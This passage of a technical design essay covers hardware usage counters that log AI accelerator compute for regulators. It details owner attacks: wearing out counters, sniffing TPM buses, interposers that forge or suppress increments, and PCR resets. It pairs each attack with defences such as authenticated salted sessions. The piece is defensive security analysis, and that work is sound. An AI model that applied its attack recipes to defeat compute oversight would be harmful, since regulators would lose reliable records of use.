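The minimal scheme already has the accelerator read the counter after each increment. The accelerator should also check that the value is exactly one higher than before, and treat any other value as a failed save. This catches a counter that has stopped incrementing, but it may miss a worn memory cell that stores a value correctly and loses it months later. If the counter fell from 1,500 to 1,000 while the machine was off, the owner could restore the log from hour 1,000 and it would match the counter.

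The accelerator should therefore request service before the first error. An ordinary TPM counter rises by one with each write, so its current value minus its starting value is the number of times the accelerator has written to it. The accelerator could request service when that number reaches, say, 80% of the write endurance the manufacturer guarantees. This works only if nothing else wears out the same memory.

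### An owner who wears the counter out on purpose

An owner who can send increment commands directly can easily wear out the counter. At ten increments a second, a program would use up 300,000 writes in 8.3 hours and 1.4 million in 39 hours. A strict rate limit would stretch this to weeks or months, which is still short compared with the years the owner has the hardware.

The accelerator would detect that the counter had jumped by thousands and, under the rule from the minimal scheme, record an interval of use for each missing count. The attack therefore adds thousands of intervals to the owner's recorded use as long as the counter still works. Once the counter fails, an accelerator that fails open keeps running, which gives the owner unlimited unrecorded use after one night of increments, while one that fails closed stops working.

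Failing closed is the better choice against a dishonest owner, but it creates a risk for honest ones. An intruder who controlled a data centre's computers could run the same program on every board and disable thousands of accelerators by the next morning. The remedy is to let only the accelerator raise its counter, using a key that the host computer doesn't have. The owner's other slots are harder to deal with, because a TPM may store them in the same memory as the counter, and writing to them could then wear out the counter too. A designer would have to find out from the manufacturer how the chip spreads its writes, or keep the owner from using that TPM for anything else.

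The owner can also increment the counter indirectly by restarting the accelerator. Herbert's microcontrollers are vulnerable to this because, as Zhang mentioned, the boot software writes to a counter at every start. At one restart every ten seconds, 10,000 cycles would last 28 hours. An accelerator that charges in advance also writes at every start, but each start adds a full interval to the logged use. Wearing out a TPM good for 300,000 writes would therefore log five years of continuous use with 8.8-minute intervals, or 34 years with hourly intervals.

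After the counter chip breaks, an accelerator that fails closed can still use up the allowance it has already counted, which gives it time to save its work. It should then refuse new work until someone the regulator trusts has repaired it. An honest owner would lose the use of an expensive accelerator because of a cheap part, so a design with a tight write budget also needs a quick and well-guarded way to replace the chip.

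## Where the counter chip would sit and which chips could serve

The counter chip's location largely determines how easily someone can replace it when it wears out or tamper with it while it still works. A designer can use the TPM already in the server, put a separate chip on the accelerator's board, or add a second die (piece of silicon) inside the accelerator's package.

| | Server's TPM | Chip on the accelerator's board | Second die in the package |
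|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the messages | Software on the host computer | A direct bus | Wiring inside the package |
| What the owner can reach | The software, the TPM's settings and its bus | The bus and the solder joints | Nothing, without opening the package |
| Replacing the counter | Swap the TPM or the mainboard, then set up every accelerator again | Resolder one chip and pair it again | Replace the accelerator |
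| Added cost | Mostly software | A small chip, a changed board and a factory step | A new package design and its testing |

### The server's TPM

An accelerator normally isn't wired to the server's TPM, so its commands and the TPM's answers would have to pass through software on the host computer that the owner controls.

*Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) assumes an equally hostile host, in which the attacker may control everything except the TPM, including the processor and the operating system. Signed readings with nonces keep the host from forging or reusing an answer, but it can still drop or delay messages. The paper treats this as tolerable for a digital wallet, because owners who disable their own counter can't spend their money. The same reasoning applies to an accelerator, provided it stops when it can't raise its counter.

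The practical problems are harder. The server's TPM has other jobs, such as protecting disk-encryption keys, which may use up the same write budget. The server's maker controls the TPM's platform authorisation, so the accelerator's maker couldn't set up an undeletable counter alone. When an owner moves an accelerator to another server, its counter stays behind, and if a mainboard fails, every accelerator on it loses its counter. Someone the regulator trusts would have to approve the fix each time. Engineers could, however, try this placement on servers that data centres already own.

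### A chip on the accelerator's board

A direct bus lets the accelerator send commands to the counter chip without going through the host, but this keeps the host out only if nothing else uses the bus. Many secure elements communicate over I2C, a two-wire bus that several chips can share. Microchip's *ATECC508A CryptoAuthentication Device Complete Data Sheet* (2017) describes an older secure element whose command for raising a counter contains no password or keyed checksum. If a management controller on the board shared the wires, anyone who controlled its software could raise the counter too. The counter chip should therefore share its bus only with the accelerator.

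The owner can still reach the chip with a soldering iron. O'Gara and colleagues mention November 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. A workshop that can rebuild cards in bulk can also replace a counter chip or cut its wires. This placement therefore relies on pairing the two chips and on an authenticated session between them.

### A second die in the package

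Many accelerators already combine several dies on a shared base (an interposer). Designers could add a counter die made with an older manufacturing process, so that it could include the flash memory that the newest processes lack. To tamper with the counter, an owner would have to open the package without ruining an expensive accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues still see a risk at the connections between dies, because an attacker might take a package apart and reassemble it with other parts. Pairing would help here as well, since each die could be built to work only with the dies it was paired with.

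But nobody could replace a worn counter die, so its write budget would have to outlast the accelerator by a wide margin. Heat also shortens data retention. Microchip's *2.2 Reliability* lists retention for the ATECC608B of at least 30 years at 35 °C but only 10 years at 55 °C. An accelerator under load usually runs hotter than 55 °C, so the designer would need retention figures for the temperatures inside the package.

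This option would also take the longest. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A new package with a counter die might well take as long.

Ansari describes a related proposal that puts the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-proof enclosure. An ordinary counter chip could sit in such an enclosure, and an authorised technician could still replace it. The guarantee processor would handle all data entering and leaving the AI chip, and nobody has published how much this would slow the AI chip down. A counter chip handles only a few short messages an hour, so it wouldn't cause this slowdown.

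A chip on the accelerator's board seems the best choice for a first design. It keeps the host's software out of the path between the accelerator and the counter, and a worn-out chip can be replaced without scrapping the accelerator.

### The security chips that boards already carry

Some boards already have a chip in roughly the right place. NVIDIA fits parts of its systems with an external root of trust, a separate security chip that checks firmware and attests to it. NVIDIA stores the private attestation keys in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM 2.0, depending on the component. Whichever of these holds the key signs measurements, which are hashes of the running firmware, and an outsider compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes.

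NVIDIA lists four kinds of components that have such a chip: the baseboard management controller (a small computer used to manage the server remotely), a programmable logic chip, the main processor's boot firmware, and the switches that connect the accelerators. Its BlueField network processors have both an internal and an external root of trust. For the H100, a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* traces the chain of trust from an external chip, "if present", to three controllers inside the H100, so a designer can't assume every H100 board has the external chip.

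NVIDIA documents these chips as holding keys and reporting on firmware, which isn't evidence that they have a usage counter. A chip that stores keys must have some non-volatile memory, but an accelerator could count with it only if the chip also had commands to raise and read a counter, and enough write endurance for years of updates. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, has a scheme for checking server components, which likewise collects firmware versions, certificates and signed measurements. Google's Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus are security chips of the same general kind, and they would also need counter commands and enough write endurance to serve as counters.

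Ansari notes that the H100 has performance counters for arithmetic, memory access and network traffic, but these were designed for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. O'Gara and colleagues add that users can reset performance counters. The counters could supply a figure for the log but couldn't protect the log from rollback.

NVIDIA's external root of trust already has a certified identity, which is part of what it would need to serve as a usage counter. But a regulator would have to rely on NVIDIA for that identity, because NVIDIA ties every certificate in these chips to its own root certificate and doesn't support anyone else's. An American regulator might accept that, but it would be harder for the other party to a treaty to accept.

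### What secure elements offer

Secure elements with counters are already on sale, and some customers use them to measure usage. Datakey's *Use Cases for CryptoAuthentication Memory Tokens* describes a portable token containing Microchip's ATECC608B. A machine increments the counter at each operation, and the machine's supplier reads it to prepare the bill. Datakey claims that nobody can tamper with the counter, but it sells the token, and its claim is about customers who might want a smaller bill. Some accelerator owners would have far more money and motivation to tamper with a counter than those customers.

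The table compares Microchip's ATECC608 family and Infineon's OPTIGA Trust M with an ordinary TPM 2.0 counter. The shortest interval for each secure element is five years divided by its counter's limit.

| | ATECC608 | OPTIGA Trust M | TPM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of counters | 2 | 4 | Depends on the model |
| Limit of each counter | Highest value 2,097,151 | 600,000 updates | 64-bit value, so wear comes first |
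| Memory endurance | 400,000 writes per byte at 85 °C (608B) | 2 million updates across all stored objects | 300,000 to 1.4 million writes, as later papers repeat it |
| Shortest interval over five years | 75 seconds | 4.4 minutes | 1.9 to 8.8 minutes |
| Time per update | 5 ms typical, 20 ms maximum (older 508A) | Slower after heavy use of keys | About 100 ms |
| Authenticated reading | Keyed checksum or signature that covers the value | Encrypted connection over the bus | HMAC session or signed reading |
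| Security rating | JIL High (608C) | Common Criteria EAL6+ (high), for the hardware | Depends on the model |

The figures for the ATECC608 come from different versions of the chip. According to Microchip's *CryptoAuthentication ATECC608C Summary Data Sheet* (2023), the 608C keeps all the commands of the 608B, so the counter's limit should carry over. The update time comes from the older ATECC508A, so a designer would have to measure it on the current part.

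To get a counter reading that nobody can forge, the accelerator first has the ATECC608B load a nonce. The chip then hashes the counter's value together with the nonce, as Microchip's *5.3.4.5 GenDig* describes. It computes a checksum over the result with a secret key, and the accelerator repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. Microchip's *5.3.4 GenDig Command* also allows a signature at this step. Infineon's *OPTIGA Trust M Datasheet* describes a different method, a "Shielded Connection" that encrypts the traffic between the secure element and the chip that uses it.

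The OPTIGA's *Data and Key Store Overview* lists a limit of 600,000 updates per counter and a total of 2 million for everything the chip stores, including updates the chip makes for its own purposes. Four counters at full use would exceed that total, since they would need 2.4 million updates. Some of the chip's internal writes come from using keys. Infineon describes a security-event count that rises by one with each protected operation, such as a signature or a decryption, and falls by one after a set time. The chip saves this count in non-volatile memory, but batches the writes to reduce wear. Once the count passes 127, the chip responds more and more slowly, to hinder attackers who need to watch many operations. An accelerator that saves hourly would never come close to 127. An owner who could send commands to the chip might trigger the delay on purpose, but the accelerator's allowance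 limits how much work the delay could hide.

Both security ratings are high, but they measure different things. JIL High is the top score on a scale European laboratories use to rate how hard smart cards and similar chips are to attack. EAL6+ is near the top of the seven levels of Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, and mainly describes how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product. Neither rating covers the wires on an accelerator's board. Infineon's claim covers the hardware, so a designer should ask whether the laboratory also examined the firmware that runs the counters.

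The manufacturers also differ in how openly they share documentation. Microchip releases the 608C's full data sheet only under a non-disclosure agreement, whereas Infineon's *OPTIGA Trust M* product page advertises documentation without one. Each side's engineers in a treaty would want to study the chip, so open documentation could matter more than a small difference in ratings. A designer should compare the rival NXP SE05x and STMicroelectronics STSAFE families in the same way.

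### Why a low maximum can matter more than endurance

The maximum count of 2,097,151 determines how long an ATECC608B counter will last. At that value the counter stops, even if its memory is in perfect condition. Microchip's *5.1.1 Counter Command* specifies an error code for any attempt to go higher, and the ATECC508A's data sheet states that nobody can reset the counter. The ATECC608B's memory is guaranteed for only 400,000 writes per byte, but the counter presumably spreads its writes over several bytes, and memory often works for some time after its guaranteed number of writes.

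That is more than enough for hourly saves, which need about 44,000 increments in five years, but a counter that incremented every second would run out after 24 days. The earlier example, with one increment for each block of 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, used about 316,000 increments over five years of continuous work. An accelerator ten times as fast with the same block size would need 3.16 million, and its counter would run out after about three years and four months.

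Someone who can send commands over the bus can use up the counter much sooner. The ATECC508A typically takes 5 milliseconds per increment, so 2,097,151 increments take just under three hours. At the maximum of 20 milliseconds, they take less than twelve hours. The accelerator must treat the error from an exhausted counter as a failed save, as with a locked TPM counter, and would then need a new counter chip.

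The accelerator can double the range by using the sum of both counters, since neither can go down. Designers should first check whether Counter 0 is attached to a key. On the ATECC508A, a product's manufacturer can attach Counter 0 to a key, and the chip then raises the counter each time anyone uses that key. If the accelerator used that key for its checksums, reading the counter would raise it. Counter 1 can't be attached to a key, so it is safer when one counter is enough.

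Power cuts can also use up part of the counter's range. Microchip designed the counter never to lose counts, but warns that an interrupted increment can raise it by more than one. The accelerator has to count the whole jump as use, as it does with an orderly TPM counter.

### Eight accelerators on one TPM

AI servers often contain eight accelerators. If all eight used the server's TPM, they would have to divide its write budget. The shortest interval between saves for each accelerator, over five years, would be:

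| Writes the TPM can bear | One accelerator | Eight accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 1.9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 300,000 | 8.8 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 3.5 hours |

Hourly saves seemed well within a TPM's write limit for one accelerator, but eight accelerators sharing one TPM would need about 350,000 writes, which exceeds the limit of a TPM at the bottom of the usual range. Giving each accelerator its own secure element avoids splitting one chip's writes among them, and the chip costs very little compared with an accelerator.

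The accelerators also can't simply share one counter. If accelerator A saves its log at 1,500 and accelerator B then raises the counter to 1,501, A's log looks one entry short even though nobody has altered it. Each accelerator needs its own counter or a way to prove which increments came from the others.

### Making one counter serve many

Sarmenta and colleagues faced a stricter version of this problem with TPM 1.2 chips, which were required to store only four counters and let users increment just one of them between restarts. The researchers proposed two ways to build many "virtual" counters from that single physical one.

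The first works with an unmodified chip and treats the physical counter as a clock. A virtual counter's value is the clock's reading at its last increment, and the TPM signs a certificate for every increment. Suppose accelerator A last saved at 1,501 and the clock now reads 1,508. To prove that A's log is current, the host must produce the certificates for 1,502 to 1,508 and show that none of them belongs to A. This is easy while all eight accelerators save regularly. But if A is switched off for 90 days while the other seven save hourly, the host needs more than 15,000 certificates to prove that A's log is current. A power failure can also destroy a certificate before the host saves it. The host then can't prove that any virtual counter last incremented before the missing certificate is current.

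Their second proposal uses a hash tree. The host stores each virtual counter's identity and value in ordinary memory and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers them all. For four counters whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

*R = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )*

The TPM keeps only *R* in its protected memory. To raise the third counter from 1,500 to 1,501, the TPM and the host go through these steps:

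1. The host sends the TPM the third counter's current record, along with *d* and *H(a ‖ b)*.
2. The TPM hashes the record to get *c*, computes the root, and compares it with the stored *R*. If the host had sent an old value, such as 1,000, the two wouldn't match and the TPM would refuse.
3. The TPM raises the value to 1,501, computes the new root in the same way and stores it in place of *R*.
4. It signs a certificate with the new value and the caller's nonce.

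Each update needs three neighbouring hashes in a tree of eight counters and only 32, or 640 bytes, in a tree of four billion. Sarmenta and colleagues used timings from a Broadcom TPM 1.2 to estimate that an update to the larger tree would take 1.7 seconds, more than half of it for the signature. They couldn't test the scheme on a real TPM because it needs a new command that no chip had.

A hash tree reduces the number of hardware counters needed but doesn't by itself reduce writes, since every update stores a new root. Updating several virtual counters together does. Sarmenta and colleagues suggested this to reduce the number of signatures, but for accelerators the lower wear would matter more. If all eight accelerators saved in one batch, a TPM good for 300,000 writes would again allow each to save every 8.8 minutes, instead of every 70. An accelerator that used up its allowance early would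 have to wait for the next batch or use an extra write.

With an ordinary TPM counter, a trusted component outside the TPM would have to manage the tree. One accelerator could collect the log heads of all eight, hash them into a root, increment the counter, and sign the root together with the new value. Each of the others would check that the root includes its own latest log head before starting the work that the batch covers. However, an owner who extracted the signing accelerator's key could sign false roots for all eight, whereas with separate counters a stolen key would compromise only one log.

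Both versions of the tree also depend on data that the owner stores. The root can expose a false or outdated record, but it can't be used to recover a lost one. If the owner deletes the tree or a disk fails, none of the eight accelerators can prove that its log is current. An honest owner can guard against this by keeping copies in several places, which is safe because an outdated copy won't match the root.

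As with a missing counter, the accelerators must not respond to a missing tree by starting a new one. The design by Sarmenta and colleagues includes a reset command that clears part of the tree if the TPM's owner authorises it, and in a data centre the owner is the likely attacker. Each new virtual counter gets a random identifier, so an accelerator can tell a counter created after a reset from the old one, but only if it has the old counter's identifier stored. The factory could burn that identifier into the accelerator's fuses. After a reset, all eight accelerators would then stop until someone the regulator trusts had set them up again.

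## Listening to and altering the traffic of a discrete TPM

If the counter is outside the accelerator's package, every reading and increment crosses wires that the owner can reach. Most research on such wires concerns disk-encryption keys in laptops, but the same weaknesses would let an accelerator's owner falsify a count.

### Why a separate chip exposes its messages

A discrete TPM uses one of three buses. LPC (Low Pin Count) is common in older PCs and SPI (Serial Peripheral Interface) in newer ones. I2C, a two-wire bus used by many secure elements, is more common in embedded devices. All three carry bits as voltages along copper traces between two chips, and any device that touches the traces can read them. The buses have no encryption of their own, so the chips at either end have to provide any protection.

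Engineers call passively recording these signals "sniffing". Secura, a security company, considers sniffing attacks inherent to the design of discrete TPMs, because a separate chip has to share a bus with every device that communicates with it.

The messages are also simple. *TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) describes a ten-byte header at the start of each command, which contains the message's length, the requested operation and a tag showing whether the command belongs to a protected session. The reply has a similar header with a result code. If the accelerator reads its counter without a session, the count follows in the reply as eight plain bytes, and an attacker can turn 1,500 into 1,000 by changing only two of them.

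### Disk keys that crossed the bus unencrypted

BitLocker protects a Windows computer's disk key with a second key, the volume master key. In the default configuration, the TPM releases this key at each boot, without requiring a PIN, if its measurements of the startup software match the expected values. This keeps a thief from reading the disk in another computer, but it relies on nobody listening when the key travels from the TPM to the processor.

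Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) showed that this assumption fails on LPC. The company recorded the unencrypted volume master key on an HP laptop with a TPM 1.2 and on a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with a TPM 2.0, then decrypted the Surface's drive. A recording device that cost about 40 New Zealand dollars was enough. The TPM 2.0 could have encrypted its reply, but Windows didn't request encryption. Microsoft replied that it knew of the attack, that the default configuration wasn't meant to stop it, and that worried customers should require a PIN or other authentication before startup.

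Nurmi (2020) captured the same key over SPI on a Dell laptop. The TPM's contacts were too small to reach easily, so he listened at the larger flash chip that stores the boot firmware, which shared the TPM's bus. With automated tools, an attacker would need the laptop for only a few minutes. This is another reason to give an accelerator's counter chip its own bus, since any other chip on the same wires may offer an easier place to listen.

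Newer laptops have the same weakness. *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops* (Tom's Hardware, February 2024) reported that Stu Kennedy had captured the key on a 2023 Lenovo X1 Carbon. In November 2024, the security company NVISO repeated the attack under Windows 11 on the same Dell model Nurmi had used. The laptop was several years old, but NVISO chose it because its TPM works the same way as those in current Dell and HP business models. The recording device cost about 300 euros.

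A PIN protects a stolen laptop because the TPM won't release the key without it. But as Nurmi points out, the key still crosses the bus after someone enters the correct PIN. A thief is rarely able to record the bus at that moment, whereas an accelerator's owner can record it during every boot.

Software can fix the exposure by encrypting the messages. Phoronix's *Linux 6.10 Adding TPM Bus Encryption & Integrity Protection* describes a 2024 change to the Linux kernel that does this. HP (2026) announced TPM Guard, which uses hardware and firmware to encrypt the link and tie the TPM to one computer.

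### The reply that attackers need access and skill

Dell responded to the BitLocker research in February 2024. It argued that an attacker must be skilled, open the case, and work out a new technique for each model. It concluded that the attacks don't scale, because PC designs change often. Dell also offers a feature that detects an opened case and can stop the computer from starting.

This is a fair answer for a company worried about lost laptops, but it is much weaker for accelerators, whose owner has access from the first day. A data centre may contain thousands of identical boards, so an owner who adapts an attack to one model can reuse it thousands of times. Administrators also decide what happens when someone opens the case of a Dell PC, and in a data centre the administrators work for the owner.

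The attack also seems to be getting easier to learn. HP says it takes under a minute, $20 of hardware and minimal training. HP benefits from making the attack sound easy because it has a product to sell, while Dell benefits from making it sound hard. But NVISO, which sells neither company's laptops, estimated that the whole job would usually take a few hours at most. In ITPro's *It’s not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole*, HP's Ian Pratt describes a training session at the Black Hat security conference that taught people to capture the keys and defeat the switch that detects a removed cover. He expects a new TPM standard based on HP's work to take a couple of years to roll out.

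In a 2018 mailing list thread, *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, Linux developers had already disagreed about whom a TPM should protect against. James Bottomley argued that a TPM should attest to the state of a device held by someone the device's issuer doesn't entirely trust, such as an employee with a company laptop. Sakkinen thought the classic case was protecting that employee's data from outsiders. Gunthorpe argued that TPMs had never been meant to protect boot measurements from physical attacks, and that the hardware guaranteed only that nobody could steal the secrets inside.

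An accelerator that reports on its owner fits the case Bottomley describes. If Gunthorpe is right about what the hardware guarantees, those guarantees do little for a counter on the bus, because the count isn't secret.

### What TPM Genie could forge

A bus interposer sits between two chips and can read, block, change or forge the messages they exchange. Boone, of the security company NCC Group, built one called TPM Genie and placed it on an I2C bus between a computer and its TPM. His main target was the record of boot measurements.

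A TPM stores these measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only send a new measurement *m*, usually the hash of the next program to run, which the TPM combines with the old value:

*PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)*

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. But the TPM cannot check that the *m* it receives is the one the processor sent. TPM Genie replaced the measurement in transit. If an attacker had altered the boot software, the interposer could substitute the hash of the original software, and the TPM, though working correctly, would hold a false record of the boot.

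Boone lists several protections that fail as a result:

- Measured boot no longer reveals altered software.
- In remote attestation, the TPM signs its PCRs for an outsider, so it now signs false values.
- Sealed storage releases a secret only when the PCRs have the right values, and the interposer can supply those.

None of this required extracting a key from the TPM or opening it.

TPM Genie could also choose the random numbers that the computer obtained from the TPM. This weakens any key made from them and can also weaken nonces. The Linux kernel of the time got the nonces for some protected sessions from the TPM, so an interposer could pick them. An accelerator should generate its own nonces, because an owner who controls them can make an old answer look new.

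Third, the interposer could send replies with false lengths. Boone found more than 30 memory errors in the software that reads TPM replies, and he used one to crash the Linux kernel. Another was in the code that tboot, an open-source boot program, uses to read an NV index on a TPM 2.0. An accelerator would read its counter the same way. The tboot code copied the number of bytes stated in the reply, even if they didn't fit in the space set aside for them. An owner who found such an error in an accelerator might be able to take over its firmware, and would then not need to forge the count. The accelerator should reject any reply that doesn't have exactly the expected length. An HMAC may not be enough, because some of the code Boone examined used the length before checking whether the reply was genuine.

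### Why the TPM's own protections didn't help

TPMs already supported sessions that protect commands and replies with an HMAC. Boone found that the specification made these sessions optional for many commands and developers generally left them out wherever they could. In some cases tboot used a session, but it never checked the HMAC on the reply.

Even a correctly programmed session can be insecure from the start. The software encrypts a shared secret with a public key it gets from the TPM, and an interposer can substitute its own key and read the secret. The software can prevent this by checking the manufacturer's certificate for the TPM's key, but Boone found no driver that did so.

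His demonstration was narrower than his conclusions, because he left stealing the shared secret and supporting LPC, SPI and the TPM 2.0 command set to future work. But the industry has since accepted that interposers are a real threat. Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) assumes that an attacker on an unprotected bus can intercept and change any message. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public comment, adds an attacker who redirects some messages to a second TPM, so that the computer still receives every reply it expects. During startup, the attacker might send the true measurements to the second TPM and false ones to the real TPM, then reconnect the real one.

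The 2026 draft notes that some servers already have programmable chips between the processor and the TPM, and that an attacker who took control of them remotely could alter the traffic without adding an interposer or touching the machine. *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a 2022 OSFC conference talk, says that these attacks are getting easier as data-centre servers become more modular, and that the equipment costs under $30.

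Boone recommends soldering the TPM to the board instead of plugging it into a socket, covering it with a shield and resin, and burying the bus in an inner layer of the board. He considers it best to put the TPM inside the main processor's package. On an accelerator, the owner would need more time to get through the shield and resin on each board, and might leave damage that an inspector could see. The shield and resin wouldn't help the accelerator recognise a forged message, so they can only supplement cryptography.

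### Resetting the TPM without the computer

Each boot needs a fresh record, so PCRs return to a fixed starting value whenever the TPM resets. This is safe only if the TPM never resets while the computer keeps running. Otherwise, an attacker can start any software, reset only the TPM and send it the measurements of approved software. The TPM then reports that the computer booted the approved software.

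Kauer (2007), in *OSLO*, attacked a TPM 1.2 in this way. As a remedy, he proposed using a processor feature that starts a new, shorter chain of measurements after the computer has booted, and he wrote a boot program that used it on AMD processors. But later researchers found other ways to separate the two resets. Han, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *A Bad Dream*, used flaws in power management to reset the PCRs and forge their contents. *TPM GPIO fail* (2024) describes computers whose manufacturers had misconfigured the firmware, which let software alone set a discrete TPM's PCRs to any value.

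A stored counter survives because the TPM keeps it in non-volatile memory, which a reset doesn't erase. An NV index loses its contents at a reset only if its creator chose an attribute called CLEAR_STCLEAR, which a counter can't have. The effects of a reset differ for each kind of data in the TPM:

| Stored in the TPM | After a reset |
|---|---|
| PCRs | Back to their starting values |
| Ordinary counter | Unchanged |
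| Orderly counter | Unchanged after an orderly shutdown, otherwise possibly higher |
| NV index with CLEAR_STCLEAR | Contents lost |
| Open sessions | Lost |

The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft uses CLEAR_STCLEAR to reveal resets. Early in boot, the firmware creates an NV index with this attribute, using a key that later software can't access. If the TPM resets afterwards, the index loses its contents, and nobody can restore them until the whole computer restarts.

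So a reset can't bring a counter down from 1,500 to 1,000, but it can still do harm if the designer used PCRs to authorize actions. Suppose the accelerator kept its log-signing key in the TPM, and the TPM allowed the key to be used only when the PCRs showed approved firmware. An owner could reset the TPM, supply the approved measurements and sign a false log with the current count, so checking the counter wouldn't reveal the forgery. The minimal scheme avoids this problem because the signing key never leaves the accelerator. Since an owner can fake PCR values this way, a policy for deleting or incrementing the counter shouldn't depend on PCRs alone.

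### What sniffing reveals about a counter

An owner who records the counter's traffic learns that the count is 1,500, which is already in the log. Encrypting the count would therefore achieve little by itself.

Sniffing is useful when the traffic contains something that lets the owner impersonate one of the two chips. If the accelerator authorises increments with a plain password, the owner can read the password off the bus and send increments too. This can't lower the count, though it could wear out the memory. A session key would be far more useful, because the owner could use it to produce a false reading with a valid HMAC, which the accelerator couldn't distinguish from one sent by the TPM.

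The traffic also shows exactly when the accelerator saves, but this hardly helps the owner if the accelerator counts each interval before it starts.

### Forged readings and suppressed increments

Suppose the accelerator uses no protected session, the log and the counter both stand at 1,500, and the owner has a copy of the log from hour 1,000. The owner restores the copy and installs an interposer that subtracts 500 from every reading. The accelerator reads 1,000 and accepts the old log. After the next increment, the counter stands at 1,501, but the accelerator reads 1,001. The log and the altered reading continue to match for as long as the interposer stays in place.

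This leaves evidence in the TPM. The interposer can't forge the TPM's signature, so an auditor who asks for a signed reading gets 1,501 and finds the log 500 entries short. Removing the interposer doesn't help the owner, because the accelerator would then see the real count at the next boot.

Suppressing increments is more dangerous. The owner installs the interposer at hour 1,000, and it blocks each increment, reports success to the accelerator and returns a false value for the next reading. After 500 hours, the log stands at 1,500 but the real counter is still at 1,000. The owner then restores the log from hour 1,000 and removes the interposer. The log, the counter and any signed reading now all show 1,000, so examining the counter later cannot reveal the missing hours. An auditor who visited before the log was restored might have found a log at 1,300 and a signed reading of 1,000, a mismatch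 that should never occur. Werling and colleagues suppressed increments on AMD laptops that keep their counters in flash chips.

The defence therefore has to work while the accelerator is running. The table lists the attacks on counter traffic, the property that each one violates and what would detect it:

| Attack | What the owner does | Property violated | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
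| Forged reading | Changes 1,500 to 1,000 on the way to the accelerator | Integrity | An HMAC or signature that covers the reading |
| Replayed reading | Returns a genuine protected reading recorded at 1,000 | Freshness | A new nonce from the accelerator in each request |
| Suppressed increment | Blocks the command and reports success | Delivery of every increment | An authenticated reading after each increment, which must be exactly one higher |
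| Added increments | Sends extra increment commands | Authorisation | A counter ahead of the log |
| Redirected commands | Connects the accelerator to another TPM with a lower count | Identity of the chip | A key that only the paired TPM holds |
| Blocked traffic | Lets no messages through | Availability | No valid reply within a set time |

The accelerator detects the first three attacks by requesting a reading with a new nonce after each increment and checking the HMAC or signature on the reply. A forged reading fails the check, a replayed one contains the wrong nonce, and a suppressed increment leaves the count too low. The accelerator treats any of these as a failed save and does no further work once its allowance runs out.

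Nonces prevent replay attacks only if the rest of the protocol is sound. In 2005, Bruschi, Cavallaro and colleagues showed that an early TPM authorisation protocol was open to replay attacks, even though both sides contributed nonces. They used a model checker, a program that searches a protocol's possible states for violations. The designer of a counter would do better to use an established protocol than to invent one.

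Reading the counter reveals added increments only after they have happened, and by then they may have worn it out. To prevent them, the TPM must verify that each command comes from the accelerator and refuse any that does not, which requires an HMAC on the commands as well as on the replies.

Cryptography can't stop an owner from cutting a wire. The Trusted Computing Group leaves denial of service out of its 2026 draft, which is reasonable for a server whose owner wants it to work. But an accelerator's owner might welcome a broken connection if it stopped only the logging, so the accelerator must treat a missing reply as a failed save too.

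## Binding an accelerator to its counter chip with an authenticated session

Ordinary counter messages don't prove which chip sent them, so an owner can forge or replay them as well as suppress them. In an authenticated session, every command and reply carries an HMAC, a keyed checksum that only the accelerator and its counter chip can compute. An interposer such as TPM Genie can still block messages, but it can't alter or forge them undetected. The hard part is giving both chips the same key when the owner can read and alter everything that crosses the wires.

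### How the two chips agree on a key

A TPM can do this with a "salted" session. The session relies on the TPM's endorsement key, whose private half never leaves the chip and whose public half anyone may have. The accelerator starts the session as follows:

1. It reads the TPM's public key and checks that it belongs to the right TPM.
2. It generates two random values, a salt *s* and a nonce *N_A*. It encrypts the salt with the TPM's public key and sends both values.
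3. The TPM decrypts the salt and replies with a nonce of its own, *N_T*.
4. Both chips compute the session key *K*:

*K = KDF(s ‖ N_T ‖ N_A)*

A key derivation function (KDF) turns secret and public values into a key. An owner who records the exchange has both nonces and the encrypted salt, but can't compute *K* without the salt itself.

The accelerator has to start with the TPM's real public key, since an interposer could otherwise substitute its own, as Boone warned. The manufacturer's certificate isn't enough, because it shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, and the owner can buy another one. The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 guidance has the computer check the whole certificate chain when it first sets up the TPM. An accelerator's factory could do the same check once and then store a hash of that TPM's public key in the accelerator, which would accept only that key from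 then on.

Some products already use salted sessions. EVE, an open-source operating system for computers outside data centres, opens one before it stores or retrieves its disk-encryption key. It encrypts the salt so that only the intended TPM can recover it.

Once the session is open, the accelerator attaches an HMAC to each command, and the TPM attaches one to each reply. In simplified notation:

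*command: HMAC(K ‖ p, H(command) ‖ N_A ‖ N_T ‖ flags)*

*reply: HMAC(K ‖ p, H(reply) ‖ N_T′ ‖ N_A ‖ flags)*

The value before the comma is the key. *H(command)* covers the operation, its parameters and the Name of the counter, so an owner can't divert an increment to another slot. *H(reply)* covers the result code and any data, such as the count. The accelerator generates a new *N_A* for every command, and the TPM replaces *N_T* with a new *N_T′* in every reply, so a recorded message fails the check if the owner resends it.

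The password *p* belongs to the counter's slot. Without it, the session would authenticate the TPM to the accelerator but would not authenticate the accelerator to the TPM, because anyone can encrypt a salt with the TPM's public key. If only the accelerator knows *p*, only the accelerator can produce a valid increment command. The password is part of the HMAC key and never crosses the bus in this kind of session.

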